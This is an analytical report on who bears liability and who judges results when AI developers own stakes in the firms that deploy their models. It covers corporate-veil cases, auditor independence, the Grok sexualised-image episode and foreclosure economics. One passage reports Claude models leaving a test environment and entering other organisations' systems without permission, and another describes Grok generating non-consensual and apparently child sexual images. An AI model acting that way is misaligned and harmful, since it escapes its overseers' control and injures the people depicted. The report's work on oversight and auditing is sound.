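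Courts occasionally ignore the separation between a company and its owner, usually when the owner has treated the company as an extension of itself and used it to commit fraud or a similar injustice. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil. Courts are unlikely to do this to a developer that keeps separate accounts and gives its integrator enough money to operate.

The more relevant exception here is for a parent that does the harmful thing itself. The leading American case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), about a chemical plant in Michigan that had polluted the ground beneath it. A subsidiary of CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had run the plant, and the federal government wanted the parent to help pay for the cleanup. The Supreme Court decided unanimously that owning and controlling the subsidiary was not enough to make CPC liable. CPC would be liable if it had operated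 the plant itself, which meant managing or directing work related to pollution, such as waste disposal.

The Court considered it normal for an investor to monitor a subsidiary's performance, approve its budgets and set its general policies, and none of these makes the parent liable. It also presumed that a person who is a director of both companies acts for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. But G.R.D. Williams, an environmental manager at CPC, the parent company, had played a conspicuous part in decisions about the plant's toxic waste. He held no position at the subsidiary, so he could only have been acting for CPC. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to determine what he had done.

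### Do embedded engineers change the answer?

An embedded engineer can be in much the same position as Williams. The developer might employ and pay an engineer who works at the clinics but holds no position at them or at the integrator. If that engineer decides that the system may bill the insurer whenever it rates a code as 90% reliable, and that setting causes the overcharging, the developer has done more than own shares or set a budget.

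*Bestfoods* differs from this situation in three ways. First, it interpreted an environmental statute that makes the operator of a plant pay for the cleanup. No American statute makes the "operator" of a billing system pay for its errors, so the clinics or the insurer would have to show that the engineer was negligent. Second, the engineer may have given advice that the clinics' managers were free to reject. Third, a developer can formally lend staff to the integrator, so that for a year they take orders from the integrator and count as its staff. OpenAI is temporarily lending engineers to the Deployment Company, and the terms of those loans could determine which company is liable for a bad setting.

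The argument also applies when the developer has no stake in the deployer. The Supreme Court wrote that anyone who operates a polluting plant is liable, even a saboteur who sneaks in at night. Similarly, a developer whose engineer carelessly configures an arm's-length customer's system may be liable for that mistake. The engineer's conduct brings the developer closer to liability, and a stake matters mainly because it makes such close involvement more likely.

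English law goes a little further. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), a case about pollution from a copper mine in Zambia, the UK Supreme Court allowed villagers to sue the mine's British parent. Whether a parent owes a duty to people its subsidiary harms depends on how far the parent took over, supervised or advised on the work. A parent can acquire this duty by publishing safety rules for the whole group and taking steps to apply them, or by claiming to supervise a subsidiary even if it doesn't.

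A developer that extends its safety rules to the firms it owns, and sends its best engineers to apply them, becomes easier to sue. This gives it a reason to keep its distance, even though its engineers are the people most likely to notice that the bills are wrong. The incentive is probably limited, since a developer that wants customers has other reasons to send engineers. But lawyers may well advise that the engineers only "recommend" a human check and leave the decision, in writing, to the clinic.

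### An accounting firm with a developer among its owners

In accounting, these rules combine with older rules about who may own firms in the profession. Suppose that, as at Thrive Holdings, a developer owns part of a holding company that buys an accounting firm. In this example the developer's stake is 10%, and its engineers then build a system that drafts tax returns.

The holding company can't buy the whole firm if the firm audits companies' accounts. American states generally require certified public accountants to hold a majority of an audit firm's ownership and votes, and EU law requires approved auditors or audit firms to hold a majority of the votes. Investors in the United States get around this by splitting the firm in two. The accountants keep a small company that signs the audits. The investors own a larger one that does the tax and consulting work, employs most of the staff, and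 leases people, offices and software to the audit company. Private equity firms have bought into many accounting firms this way. One of these investors, Hellman & Friedman, bought into Baker Tilly in 2024 and now also co-owns Ode.

The split leaves accountants with the votes on audits, but not with control over the software they use. If the services company supplies that software, the auditors will use the developer's model even though the developer has no say over any audit.

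Auditors must also be independent of the companies they audit. Under US Securities and Exchange Commission rules, an audit firm may not have a direct financial interest in a client, or a direct business relationship with it except as an ordinary customer. The rules count the audit firm's parents, subsidiaries and associated entities as part of the firm. Suppose the developer owns 8% of a software company that the firm audits. If the developer counted as an associated entity, the firm would have to give up the client or the developer would have to sell its shares. The developer probably doesn't count if it has 10% of the audit firm's holding company and no board seat. It probably would count if it had a majority, and the accounting firm could then lose a lot of audit work if the developer invested in dozens of startups.

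Accountants don't have to be independent to prepare tax returns, but the one who signs a return as its paid preparer is responsible for it, regardless of what software drafted it. Say the firm prepares 6,000 business returns and the model applies an expired tax break to 5% of them, so 300 clients each underpay by $20,000. They owed that money anyway, so it isn't a loss, but the tax authority can add a 20% penalty, or $4,000 per client, and correcting each return costs $1,000. In total, the clients lose $1.5 million.

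The services company's insurance would normally cover that. But if the error goes unnoticed for years and the losses reach $30 million, a services company with $7 million of insurance and $8 million of its own assets could cover at most half of them.

| Who bears the loss | Losses of $1.5 million | Losses of $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $1.5 million | $7.0 million |
| Other owners of the holding company | Nothing | $7.2 million |
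| Developer, through its 10% stake | Nothing | $0.8 million |
| Clients | Nothing | $15.0 million |

The clients would want to recover the missing $15 million from the developer. They have no contract with it, and the services company's contract probably makes the services company responsible for checking the model's output, as OpenAI's standard terms do for its customers. The clients could argue, along the lines of *Bestfoods*, that the developer's engineers had run the system and carelessly decided that accountants need review only one return in 20. But many American states restrict negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money and suffered no injury or property damage. The holding company is a more promising defendant if its managers told the accountants to stop checking.

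The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and can make the maker of a defective component liable along with the maker of the whole. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but they too exclude purely financial losses. In accounting, a developer's mistakes mostly cause outsiders financial losses, which are the hardest kind for them to sue over.

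### Grok on X

In every example so far, different owners control different parts of the chain. By contrast, xAI, which trains Grok, had owned all of X since March 2025, so in early 2026 one group supplied the model, ran the platform and published the results.

In late December 2025, soon after X made it easier to edit pictures with Grok, people began replying to photographs of women with requests for Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often posted the edited images publicly, including some made from photographs of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

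Musk first put the responsibility on users, saying they would face consequences if they made illegal content. On January 9, X limited the feature in replies to paying subscribers. Several days later it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

By then authorities in many countries had started to act.

| Authority | Company or service | Law | Action in 2026 |
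|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Grok | Rules on online content | Blocked it in January, then restored access after assurances about safeguards |
| Ofcom, the UK's media regulator | X | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation on January 12 |
| California's attorney general | xAI | State laws on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Ordered it on January 16 to stop |
| European Commission | X | Digital Services Act | Opened proceedings on January 26 |
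| UK Information Commissioner | X's Irish company and xAI | Data protection law | Opened investigations on February 3 |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | X's Irish company | General Data Protection Regulation | Opened an inquiry on February 17 |

French prosecutors, who were already conducting a criminal investigation into X, searched its Paris offices in February. In March, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making such images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeyed.

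The second column of the table shows that authorities pursued different companies even though X and xAI had the same owner. Platform regulators pursued X, California pursued xAI, and the UK Information Commissioner investigated both. Ofcom had the most trouble. It could investigate images on X because the Online Safety Act covers services on which people share material with each other. But it concluded that, because of how the Act applies to chatbots, it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app, even though the same model could make the same images there.

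The restrictions had a similar gap. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the January changes, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even though they had often told it that the people pictured were vulnerable or had not consented.

Governments have since tried to close the gaps by regulating the images and the models directly. The British government promised in February to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. The EU's July amendments ban AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

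### Does common ownership close gaps or hide them?

People who think shared ownership closes gaps in responsibility can point out that X announced its main restrictions about three weeks after the flood of images began, before any regulator had finished an investigation. A platform that rented its model from another company would have had to persuade the supplier to change it, and each could have blamed the other. A company that owns both the developer and the deployer also can't plausibly claim that it didn't know what one of them was doing, and it usually has more money for damages than a small integrator.

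An independent platform could have switched Grok off on the first day and bought a different model. X had much less reason to, because Grok was its owner's main product. It is impossible to know whether an independent X would have done so, but shared ownership removes a customer that might have left, and the deployer can't blame a separate supplier.

Ownership can also discourage disputes that would expose faults. Suppose a faulty model costs an integrator $1 million in refunds. An independent integrator would demand the money from the developer and might sue, which would make the fault public. If the developer owns 70% of the integrator, it controls whether the integrator sues. A successful claim would cost the developer $1 million and return only $700,000 through its shares. The other owners would gain $300,000, so they might insist on a claim, but they could also settle privately. The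 AI Act requires written agreements between a system's provider and its suppliers, but these are less useful when neither side wants to enforce them.

The people who say that ownership hides responsibility are therefore right about legal claims and information, but their opponents are right that it can help with repairs if the owner has control and wants to make them. An outsider may still struggle to find out which company in the group made the decision that caused the harm. A minority stake weakens both effects, and Ode's other owners have good reason to complain about a bad model.

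Contracts could easily close some of the remaining gap. A hospital that hires the Deployment Company could ask OpenAI to guarantee its subsidiary's debts, and OpenAI has reportedly given the investors a separate guarantee. The hospital could also insist that the contract name the company responsible for each setting an embedded engineer chooses. Patients and insurers can't negotiate such terms, but the liability in the SAFE AI Act draft would let them claim directly against the developer, whether or not it owned any downstream business. The developer might then pay for an integrator's mistakes.

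## Conflicts of interest in judging one's own deployments

A court can make someone pay for a bad deployment only after somebody has noticed the problem. At the clinics, somebody has to count the wrong bills, decide whether there are enough to matter, and tell the insurer. When a developer owns part of the integrator, the people best placed to do this are employed by companies that earn less if the count is high.

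People who must judge fairly but stand to gain from one verdict have a conflict of interest. The term describes their situation, so an engineer who would lose a bonus by reporting a high error rate has a conflict even if she reports the rate correctly. A conflict of interest differs from bias, which is a tendency to be wrong in one direction, and from error, which is a wrong answer, whatever its cause.

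Suppose the billing system miscodes 3% of visits, and three reviewers with nothing at stake estimate the rate at 2%, 3% and 4%. Two of them are wrong, but their average is right. If three of the integrator's engineers all estimate 2%, they share a bias, and adding estimates from their colleagues won't correct it. Their conflict of interest might explain the bias, but so might an innocent mistake, such as leaving the busiest clinic out of the sample.

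A conflict of interest also makes reports of success less informative. Suppose a customer thinks a new system has an even chance of working. An independent tester reports success for 90% of systems that work and 10% of those that don't, so a report of success raises the customer's confidence to 90%. A tester with a conflict reports success for 95% of systems that work and half of those that don't, so its report of success raises the customer's confidence to only 66%. If that tester reports a failure, however, the customer's confidence drops to 9%, close to the 10% that would follow from an independent tester's report of failure. Customers therefore have more reason to trust a developer's reports of failure than its reports of success.

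### What auditors worry about

Accountants have long faced this problem because companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. The profession's international code of ethics lists five threats to an auditor's independence: self-interest, self-review (evaluating one's own work), advocacy (having promoted the client's case), familiarity, and intimidation. If the clinics ask an embedded engineer to assess the billing system, she could face all five. Her employer profits from the system, she built it, she persuaded the managers to use it, she eats lunch with the coders, and her boss can move her to another project.

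Self-review occurs with or without an ownership stake, since an engineer at an independent integrator also checks her own work. The stake adds self-interest, because a developer that might otherwise have readily pointed out that the integrator had installed its model badly now has a financial reason not to.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of AI developers and would bar lead auditors from holding any direct stake in the company they audit. It also recommends that audit firms avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue, and notes that other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Anthropic reportedly owns about a fifth of Ode, so it would fail the first test as an auditor of Ode's work. Anthropic has never offered to audit that work, but a small customer without engineers may have only the integrator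 and its owners to judge it.

### Four judgments after launch

After a system goes live, several decisions depend on somebody's opinion of it.

| Question | Who answers it | What the developer gains from a convenient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system work? | The integrator's engineers collect the figures, and the customer accepts or rejects them | A renewed contract and a success to advertise |
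| Is it safe to extend? | The customer's managers, usually on the integrator's advice | More use of its model |
| Should anyone report an incident? | The integrator decides what to tell the customer, who decides what to tell outsiders | No refunds or bad publicity |
| Would a rival's model do better? | The integrator recommends a model, and the customer approves it | It keeps the sale |

A majority owner can influence all four answers through the managers it appoints, while a minority owner has to rely on persuasion and its embedded engineers.

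Extending a system is riskier than it sounds because its accuracy was established in easier conditions. The clinics' system, for example, sends a bill without review only when it rates the billing code as reliable, so its accuracy may not hold if the managers let it send every bill or install it at 50 more clinics. The integrator has most of the evidence about how the system would perform, and it earns more if the managers go ahead.

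The law leaves most reporting decisions to the companies, because problems such as billing errors are too small to count as critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds 300 wrong bills tells her manager, who may tell the clinics, which may tell the insurer. Each of them can decide in good faith to investigate the problem further before passing it on.

The conflict is easiest to see in advice about rival models. Ode calls itself Claude-first, and Hornstein, in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, connects Ode's purchase of Casper Studios to an effort to get more businesses to use Claude. This is all public, and a customer who hires Ode presumably expects to get Claude, but may not know when another model would have been better.

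Suppose an integrator pays a developer $300,000 a year for its model, and a rival's model would do the same job for $200,000. If the integrator switches and keeps the saving, its profit rises by $100,000. The developer loses $300,000 in sales if it has no stake in the integrator, but its overall loss is $280,000 with a 20% stake and $230,000 with a 70% stake. The stake slightly reduces the developer's motive to oppose the switch, but it also gives the developer influence over the firm that advises the customer. In a joint venture like Ode, the other owners have a reason to ask whether Claude is the best choice, because they would gain from the switch ($80,000 if the developer held 20%).

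### Who measures the result?

Le Fil IA reports that fewer than a tenth of Ode's customers pay performance bonuses, and that Ode wants more of them to do so. According to The Information, developers and private equity firms are still working out how to charge for their joint ventures' services.

Customers have good reasons to like fees that depend on results. An integrator that gets paid only if the system works will think harder about whether it can work, and will probably turn down hopeless projects. But somebody has to measure the result, and small choices about how to measure it can greatly change the amount paid.

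Ode's project for LogicGate, for example, reportedly cut the time to set up a new client from 120 days to 90. LogicGate paid a fixed fee, but suppose it had agreed to pay $20,000 for each day cut from the average. Suppose also that the 120-day figure came from a slow quarter, that the average for the whole previous year was 110, and that four of the 40 clients since then took 180 days each because of their own delays.

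| Average before | Clients counted afterwards | Average after | Days saved | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 days | All 40 | 90 days | 20 | $400,000 |
| 120 days | All 40 | 90 days | 30 | $600,000 |
| 120 days | 36, without the delayed ones | 80 days | 40 | $800,000 |

A reasonable person could defend any of these methods. A developer that owns 20% of the integrator would have a claim on $80,000 of the difference between the lowest and highest bonuses. None of the methods shows that the AI agent saved the time, because LogicGate might have hired more staff that year.

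The customer usually checks the figure, since it pays the bonus. This works when the customer can measure the result itself and loses money if the figure is too high. It fails at the clinics, where overcharging brings in $12,000 a week. If the integrator received 10% of any increase in billings, the error would earn it $1,200 a week and leave the clinics with $10,800. Neither would have a financial reason to look for the mistake.

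Private equity can also weaken the check. A firm about to sell a portfolio company gets a higher price if buyers believe that AI has cut the company's costs. If the firm also owns part of the integrator, both sides of the service contract want the saving to look large, and the next buyer overpays if it is exaggerated. A contract can prevent much of this if it specifies, before the work starts, the baseline, which cases to count and who will count them. That person's pay should not depend on the count.

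### Evidence from factories and drug trials

The best experiment on evaluators who depend on the companies they evaluate comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly report from an environmental auditor whom they chose and paid. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But auditors and people at the plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it would cost to measure the pollution properly at most plants.

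*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that enrolled all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose half of them for a new auditing system. These plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the agency's. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

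Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit, often with a reading just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings typically vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

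Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, the experiment can't separate their effects, although other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. The plants also had an unusually strong reason to want false reports, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down, whereas most businesses that buy an AI system want to know if it doesn't work. On the other hand, a modest fee and the hope of another one the next year were enough to corrupt the system, even though Gujarat's auditors owned no part of the plants.

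Drug research is closer to the case of an AI developer with an ownership stake, since a company that tests its own drug profits if the drug succeeds. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies that compared industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. It combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), according to summaries of the review collected by Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often than those of other studies did.

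Standard checks of a study's quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, couldn't explain the difference. A sponsor's study can pass all of these checks even if the sponsor influenced the outcome through the question it asked, the study's design, the results it reported and the "spin" in its conclusions, as Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) explains. An integrator could do the same by measuring how fast the clinics send bills but not how accurate the bills are, or by publishing results only from the clinic where the deployment went well.

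Bias may not explain all of the difference. Companies probably pay for trials of products they already expect to work, and nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. We also can't tell from the review how much sponsors exaggerate, because the nineteen papers that compared the size of the effects had data too inconsistent to combine, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

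A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry, compared with 85 of 106 (80%) that also had other funders. Outside money might make researchers more objective, or outside funders might choose harder questions.

### Evidence on AI

No study isolates how owning a stake affects a developer's judgment of its deployments. Most published deployment results are success stories from parties with an interest in them, such as BBVA's account of its credit tool. LogicGate sells the agent that Ode built, so it also benefits if people believe the 90-day figure.

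Companies can disclose their conflicts of interest, which alerts readers to possible bias but doesn't let them check the results. In *IBIB* (2026), employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, describe how they tested such systems. They disclose their employer's interest and state that it paid the full computing bill of $245.99, with no free credits from model suppliers. But they keep the documents, tasks and correct answers private, and acknowledge that outsiders therefore can't disprove the results.

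There is more evidence on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The best-known dispute is about FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this, and the public learned of it only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Epoch AI later found errors in some of the questions, according to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026).

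OpenAI paid for the test and saw the answers, so outsiders had to trust its word that it hadn't trained on them. Keeping a test secret is supposed to make that trust unnecessary. OpenAI's access alone doesn't prove that it trained on the answers.

Meta submitted a conversation-tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public ranking of models, but released a substantially different version. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit".

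Outside tests often produce substantially lower scores than developers report, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Developers often prompt their models in unusual ways, which makes comparisons difficult. The higher scores could be exaggerated, but a developer may also be better than an outsider at getting good answers from its own model. A customer cares less about the reason for the gap than about whether it will get the higher score or the lower one with its own staff and data.

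In all these cases, developers judge their own models, which they would want to look good with or without a stake in an integrator. To measure the effect of the stake, researchers could have an independent team recheck the deployment results that owned and independent integrators report. If owned integrators wrongly reported success as often as auditors did under Gujarat's old system (29%), and independent ones as rarely as under the new system (6%), about 40 deployments of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference, and Ode alone works with several dozen companies.

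### The case for letting developers judge

Developers know their models better than anyone else, but can lose a great deal if a deployment fails. An outsider might spend weeks discovering a weakness that the developer's researchers already know. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a company can base its statements on inside information but has a conflict of interest, while outside assessors may have no conflict but often lack the access they need. Outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks for a test, and almost never see a model's training data or internal workings.

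Developers sometimes report their own failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. These reports deserve more trust than a flattering case study because they embarrassed the companies, but they don't show how many incidents went unreported.

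Fear of losing customers is a better safeguard against spectacular failures than against mundane ones. How much a developer loses from a failure depends on whether anyone finds out. Suppose a developer owns 70% of an integrator that will get a $50,000 bonus if it hides a fault. The developer's share is $35,000. If exposure would cost the developer $5 million in lost sales, hiding the fault is profitable on average only when the chance of exposure is below 0.7%. If exposure would cost only $200,000, hiding it is profitable at any chance below 17.5%. A break-in at an insurer would probably resemble the first case, and a few hundred wrong bills the second.

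The developers' knowledge is a good reason to involve them in finding and fixing a fault, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone whether one exists. Outsiders can find problems even with limited access. For example, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes identified safety issues that developers then fixed before releasing their models.

### Auditors whom the developer doesn't choose

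Gujarat's system could be adapted to AI deployments fairly cheaply. Suppose an integrator has 50 customers who each pay it $2 million a year, and an independent check of one deployment costs $50,000. A 0.5% levy on those fees would raise $500,000 a year, enough for ten checks. Each deployment would have a one-in-five chance of being checked each year, the same chance as for a pollution reading in Gujarat.

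Nobody can make the integrators take part. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, but no authority has such power over Ode or the Deployment Company. The requirement would have to come from customers, the integrators' liability insurers, or a new law.

Brundage and colleagues mention four possible sources of funding for audits: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that use AI for high-stakes work. They don't recommend any one of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a proposal for the industry to pool its funding under a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

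Insurers look promising as checkers because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The health insurer that pays the clinics' bills would also be motivated to check, but it has its own conflict of interest because it would be more eager to find overcharges than bills that were too low.

Finding auditors with no ties to the developers may also be difficult. Accounting firms are obvious candidates, but Deloitte and PwC already help Anthropic's customers install Claude. Brundage and colleagues want a strict separation between auditing and consulting. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has related minimum conditions. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.

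### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from hacking into systems.
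2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each must form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to have the board committee meet by then. At OpenAI, overlapping boards could make it harder to tell how independent such a committee is.

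The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called the accord morally binding, and the auditors have no deadline. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies are to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start before there is much to audit. A company that hires its own auditor can also usually decline to hire the same one again, which was the weakness of Gujarat's old system.

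Neither Ode nor the Deployment Company signed the accord, which applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models". The auditor checks the developer's controls on its models. If an agent at the clinics broke into an insurer's computers, the auditor could reasonably ask why those controls didn't prevent it. A wrong billing code involves no hacking or weapons, so it probably falls outside the audit. OpenAI could ask its auditor to include the Deployment Company. To include Ode, Anthropic would need its co-owners' agreement. Either venture's customers might also have to consent before an auditor looked at their data.

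### Embedded evaluators and frontier audits

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for months but answers to someone else. The draft SAFE AI Act, for example, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would solve much of the access problem, because an evaluator who works beside the engineers sees the complaints and failed tests that never make it into a report.

However, evaluators in long placements may grow too close to those they evaluate. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors find it impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would having someone other than the developer employ them. Location matters too. An evaluator at OpenAI's offices might learn a lot about the next model but nothing about the clinics, whose billing problems would be visible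 only at the integrator or the clinics themselves.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is broader than the accord in what auditors would examine. They would look at four kinds of risk, including harm from unreliable systems, so a billing error could count. They would also examine how the whole company makes decisions, not just its models, so they could ask OpenAI how it supervises the Deployment Company.

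But the proposal explicitly leaves out companies that only deploy or integrate models. It would cover an integrator only if the company significantly extended what a model can do, for example through further training or major new features. Brundage and colleagues argue for focusing on developers because a safer model improves every product built on it, and because nobody can fully trust an audit of a deployment unless the model has been audited too. Both points are reasonable, but they leave the deployment itself to separate assessments, which the group considers necessary but doesn't design.

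Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain from more demand for audits. Spare capacity is limited, though. The proposal estimates that the specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI, while Ode alone has about 160 engineers, according to Parekh.

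| Remedy | Who chooses the judge | Does it reach a part-owned integrator? |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks paid from a pool | Whoever runs the pool | Yes, if customers, insurers or a law require it |
| White House accord | The developer | Only where the developer's controls on its models are at issue |
| Embedded evaluators | The government or another sponsor | Only if they work at the integrator or its customers |
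| Frontier AI audits | Undecided | Indirectly, through the developer's supervision, unless the integrator significantly extends a model |

A customer doesn't need any of these schemes for ordinary failures. A human coder who works for neither the clinics nor the integrator could recheck 400 randomly chosen bills. At ten minutes a bill and $50 an hour, this would cost about $3,300, less than a third of one week's overcharges, and would estimate the 3% error rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. The health insurer has more reason than the clinics to order the check, because the clinics profit from the mistake until somebody notices it.

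## Whether an owner can shut out rivals

A clinic network that doubts its integrator's figures can hire another integrator, if that one can get a good model. A developer that owns part of the first integrator may prefer not to supply its model to the second.

Foreclosure means harming rivals by denying or worsening their access to a needed supply or to customers. Either kind could happen when a developer owns a stake in an integrator. Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude to Accenture so that more customers hire Ode, which would deny a rival integrator its supply. Or Ode could refuse to install OpenAI's models, which would deny a rival developer customers. Foreclosure can also be partial. A developer could charge rival integrators more or give them new models a few months late, and an integrator could recommend its owner's model whenever the choice is close.

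A rival may lose customers because Ode is cheaper or better, which is ordinary competition, or because an owner has shut it out. These can be hard to tell apart, because the same ownership stake can lower prices and give its owner a reason to shut out rivals.

### Why joining two sellers can lower the price

Suppose one developer supplies one integrator, and running the model costs the developer 20 per customer. The integrator's only cost is what it pays the developer. If the integrator charges a price *P*, 100 − *P* customers buy, so 20 buy at a price of 80 and 40 buy at a price of 60.

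When the two firms are separate, the integrator pays the developer a price *w* per customer and chooses the *P* that maximises its own profit, (*P* − *w*)(100 − *P*). That *P* is halfway between *w* and 100. The developer anticipates this and expects (100 − *w*)/2 customers, so it sets *w* at 60, which maximises its profit of (*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2. The integrator then charges 80 and sells to 20 customers. The developer earns 800 and the integrator 400.

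A merged firm only has to cover the real cost of 20, so it maximises (*P* − 20)(100 − *P*) by charging 60. It sells to 40 customers and earns 1,600. Customers pay a quarter less than when the firms were separate, and the owners earn 400 more than the two firms did together.

Economists call the problem a double mark-up, because the integrator adds its margin on top of the developer's. Each time the integrator loses a customer by charging more, the developer also loses 40, but a separate integrator has no reason to care about that.

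A partial stake removes only part of the double mark-up. Suppose the developer owns a share *s* of the integrator and sets the model's price, while the integrator's managers still maximise the integrator's profit. The developer's best price is then 100 − 80/(2 − *s*).

| Developer's stake | Price of the model | Price to customers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 20% | 56 | 78 | 22 |
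| 70% | 38 | 69 | 31 |
| 100% | 20 | 60 | 40 |

A stake the size of Anthropic's reported share of Ode produces about a tenth of the full price cut, and one the size of OpenAI's share of the Deployment Company produces a little over half.

The firms could get the whole benefit without any stake. If the developer sold the model at its cost of 20 and charged the integrator a flat yearly fee of 1,000, the integrator would choose a price of 60 and keep 600 after the fee. Both would earn more than they did as separate firms with a simple price per customer. The double mark-up also shrinks when several integrators compete, since they undercut each other until their prices are close to what they pay for the model. The efficiency argument is therefore strongest where few firms can install a model well, which both developers say is the case today.

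### When a cut-off pays

Suppose there is also an independent integrator with 100 customers, all using the same developer's model. The developer earns 10 per customer from the model, and whichever integrator serves the customer earns another 30. If the developer stops supplying the independent firm, 60 of its customers move to the integrator that the developer partly owns. The other 40 switch to another developer's model.

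The developer loses 10 on each of the 40 customers who leave, or 400 in total. It loses nothing on the 60 who move, because they still use its model. The part-owned integrator earns 60 × 30 = 1,800 from its new customers, and the developer's share of that is 1,800 × *s*, where *s* is its stake. The cut-off is profitable for the developer if this share is more than 400, which means a stake above about 22%.

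In general, if the developer earns *m* per customer, the integrator earns *M*, and a fraction *d* of the rival's customers move to the part-owned firm, the cut-off pays when

*s* > *m*(1 − *d*) / (*M* × *d*).

| Developer earns per customer | Integrator earns per customer | Customers who move | Cut-off pays above a stake of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 60% | 22% |
| 20 | 30 | 60% | 44% |
| 10 | 60 | 60% | 11% |
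| 10 | 30 | 80% | 8% |
| 10 | 30 | 30% | 78% |
| 10 | 30 | 20% | Never |

A developer with a high margin on its model loses more from each customer who leaves, so it needs a larger stake in an integrator before cutting off rivals is worthwhile. A high margin at the integrator lowers the stake it needs. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. If profits followed the same ratio, the developer would need a stake of 11%. They probably don't, because a services firm spends much of its revenue on salaries.

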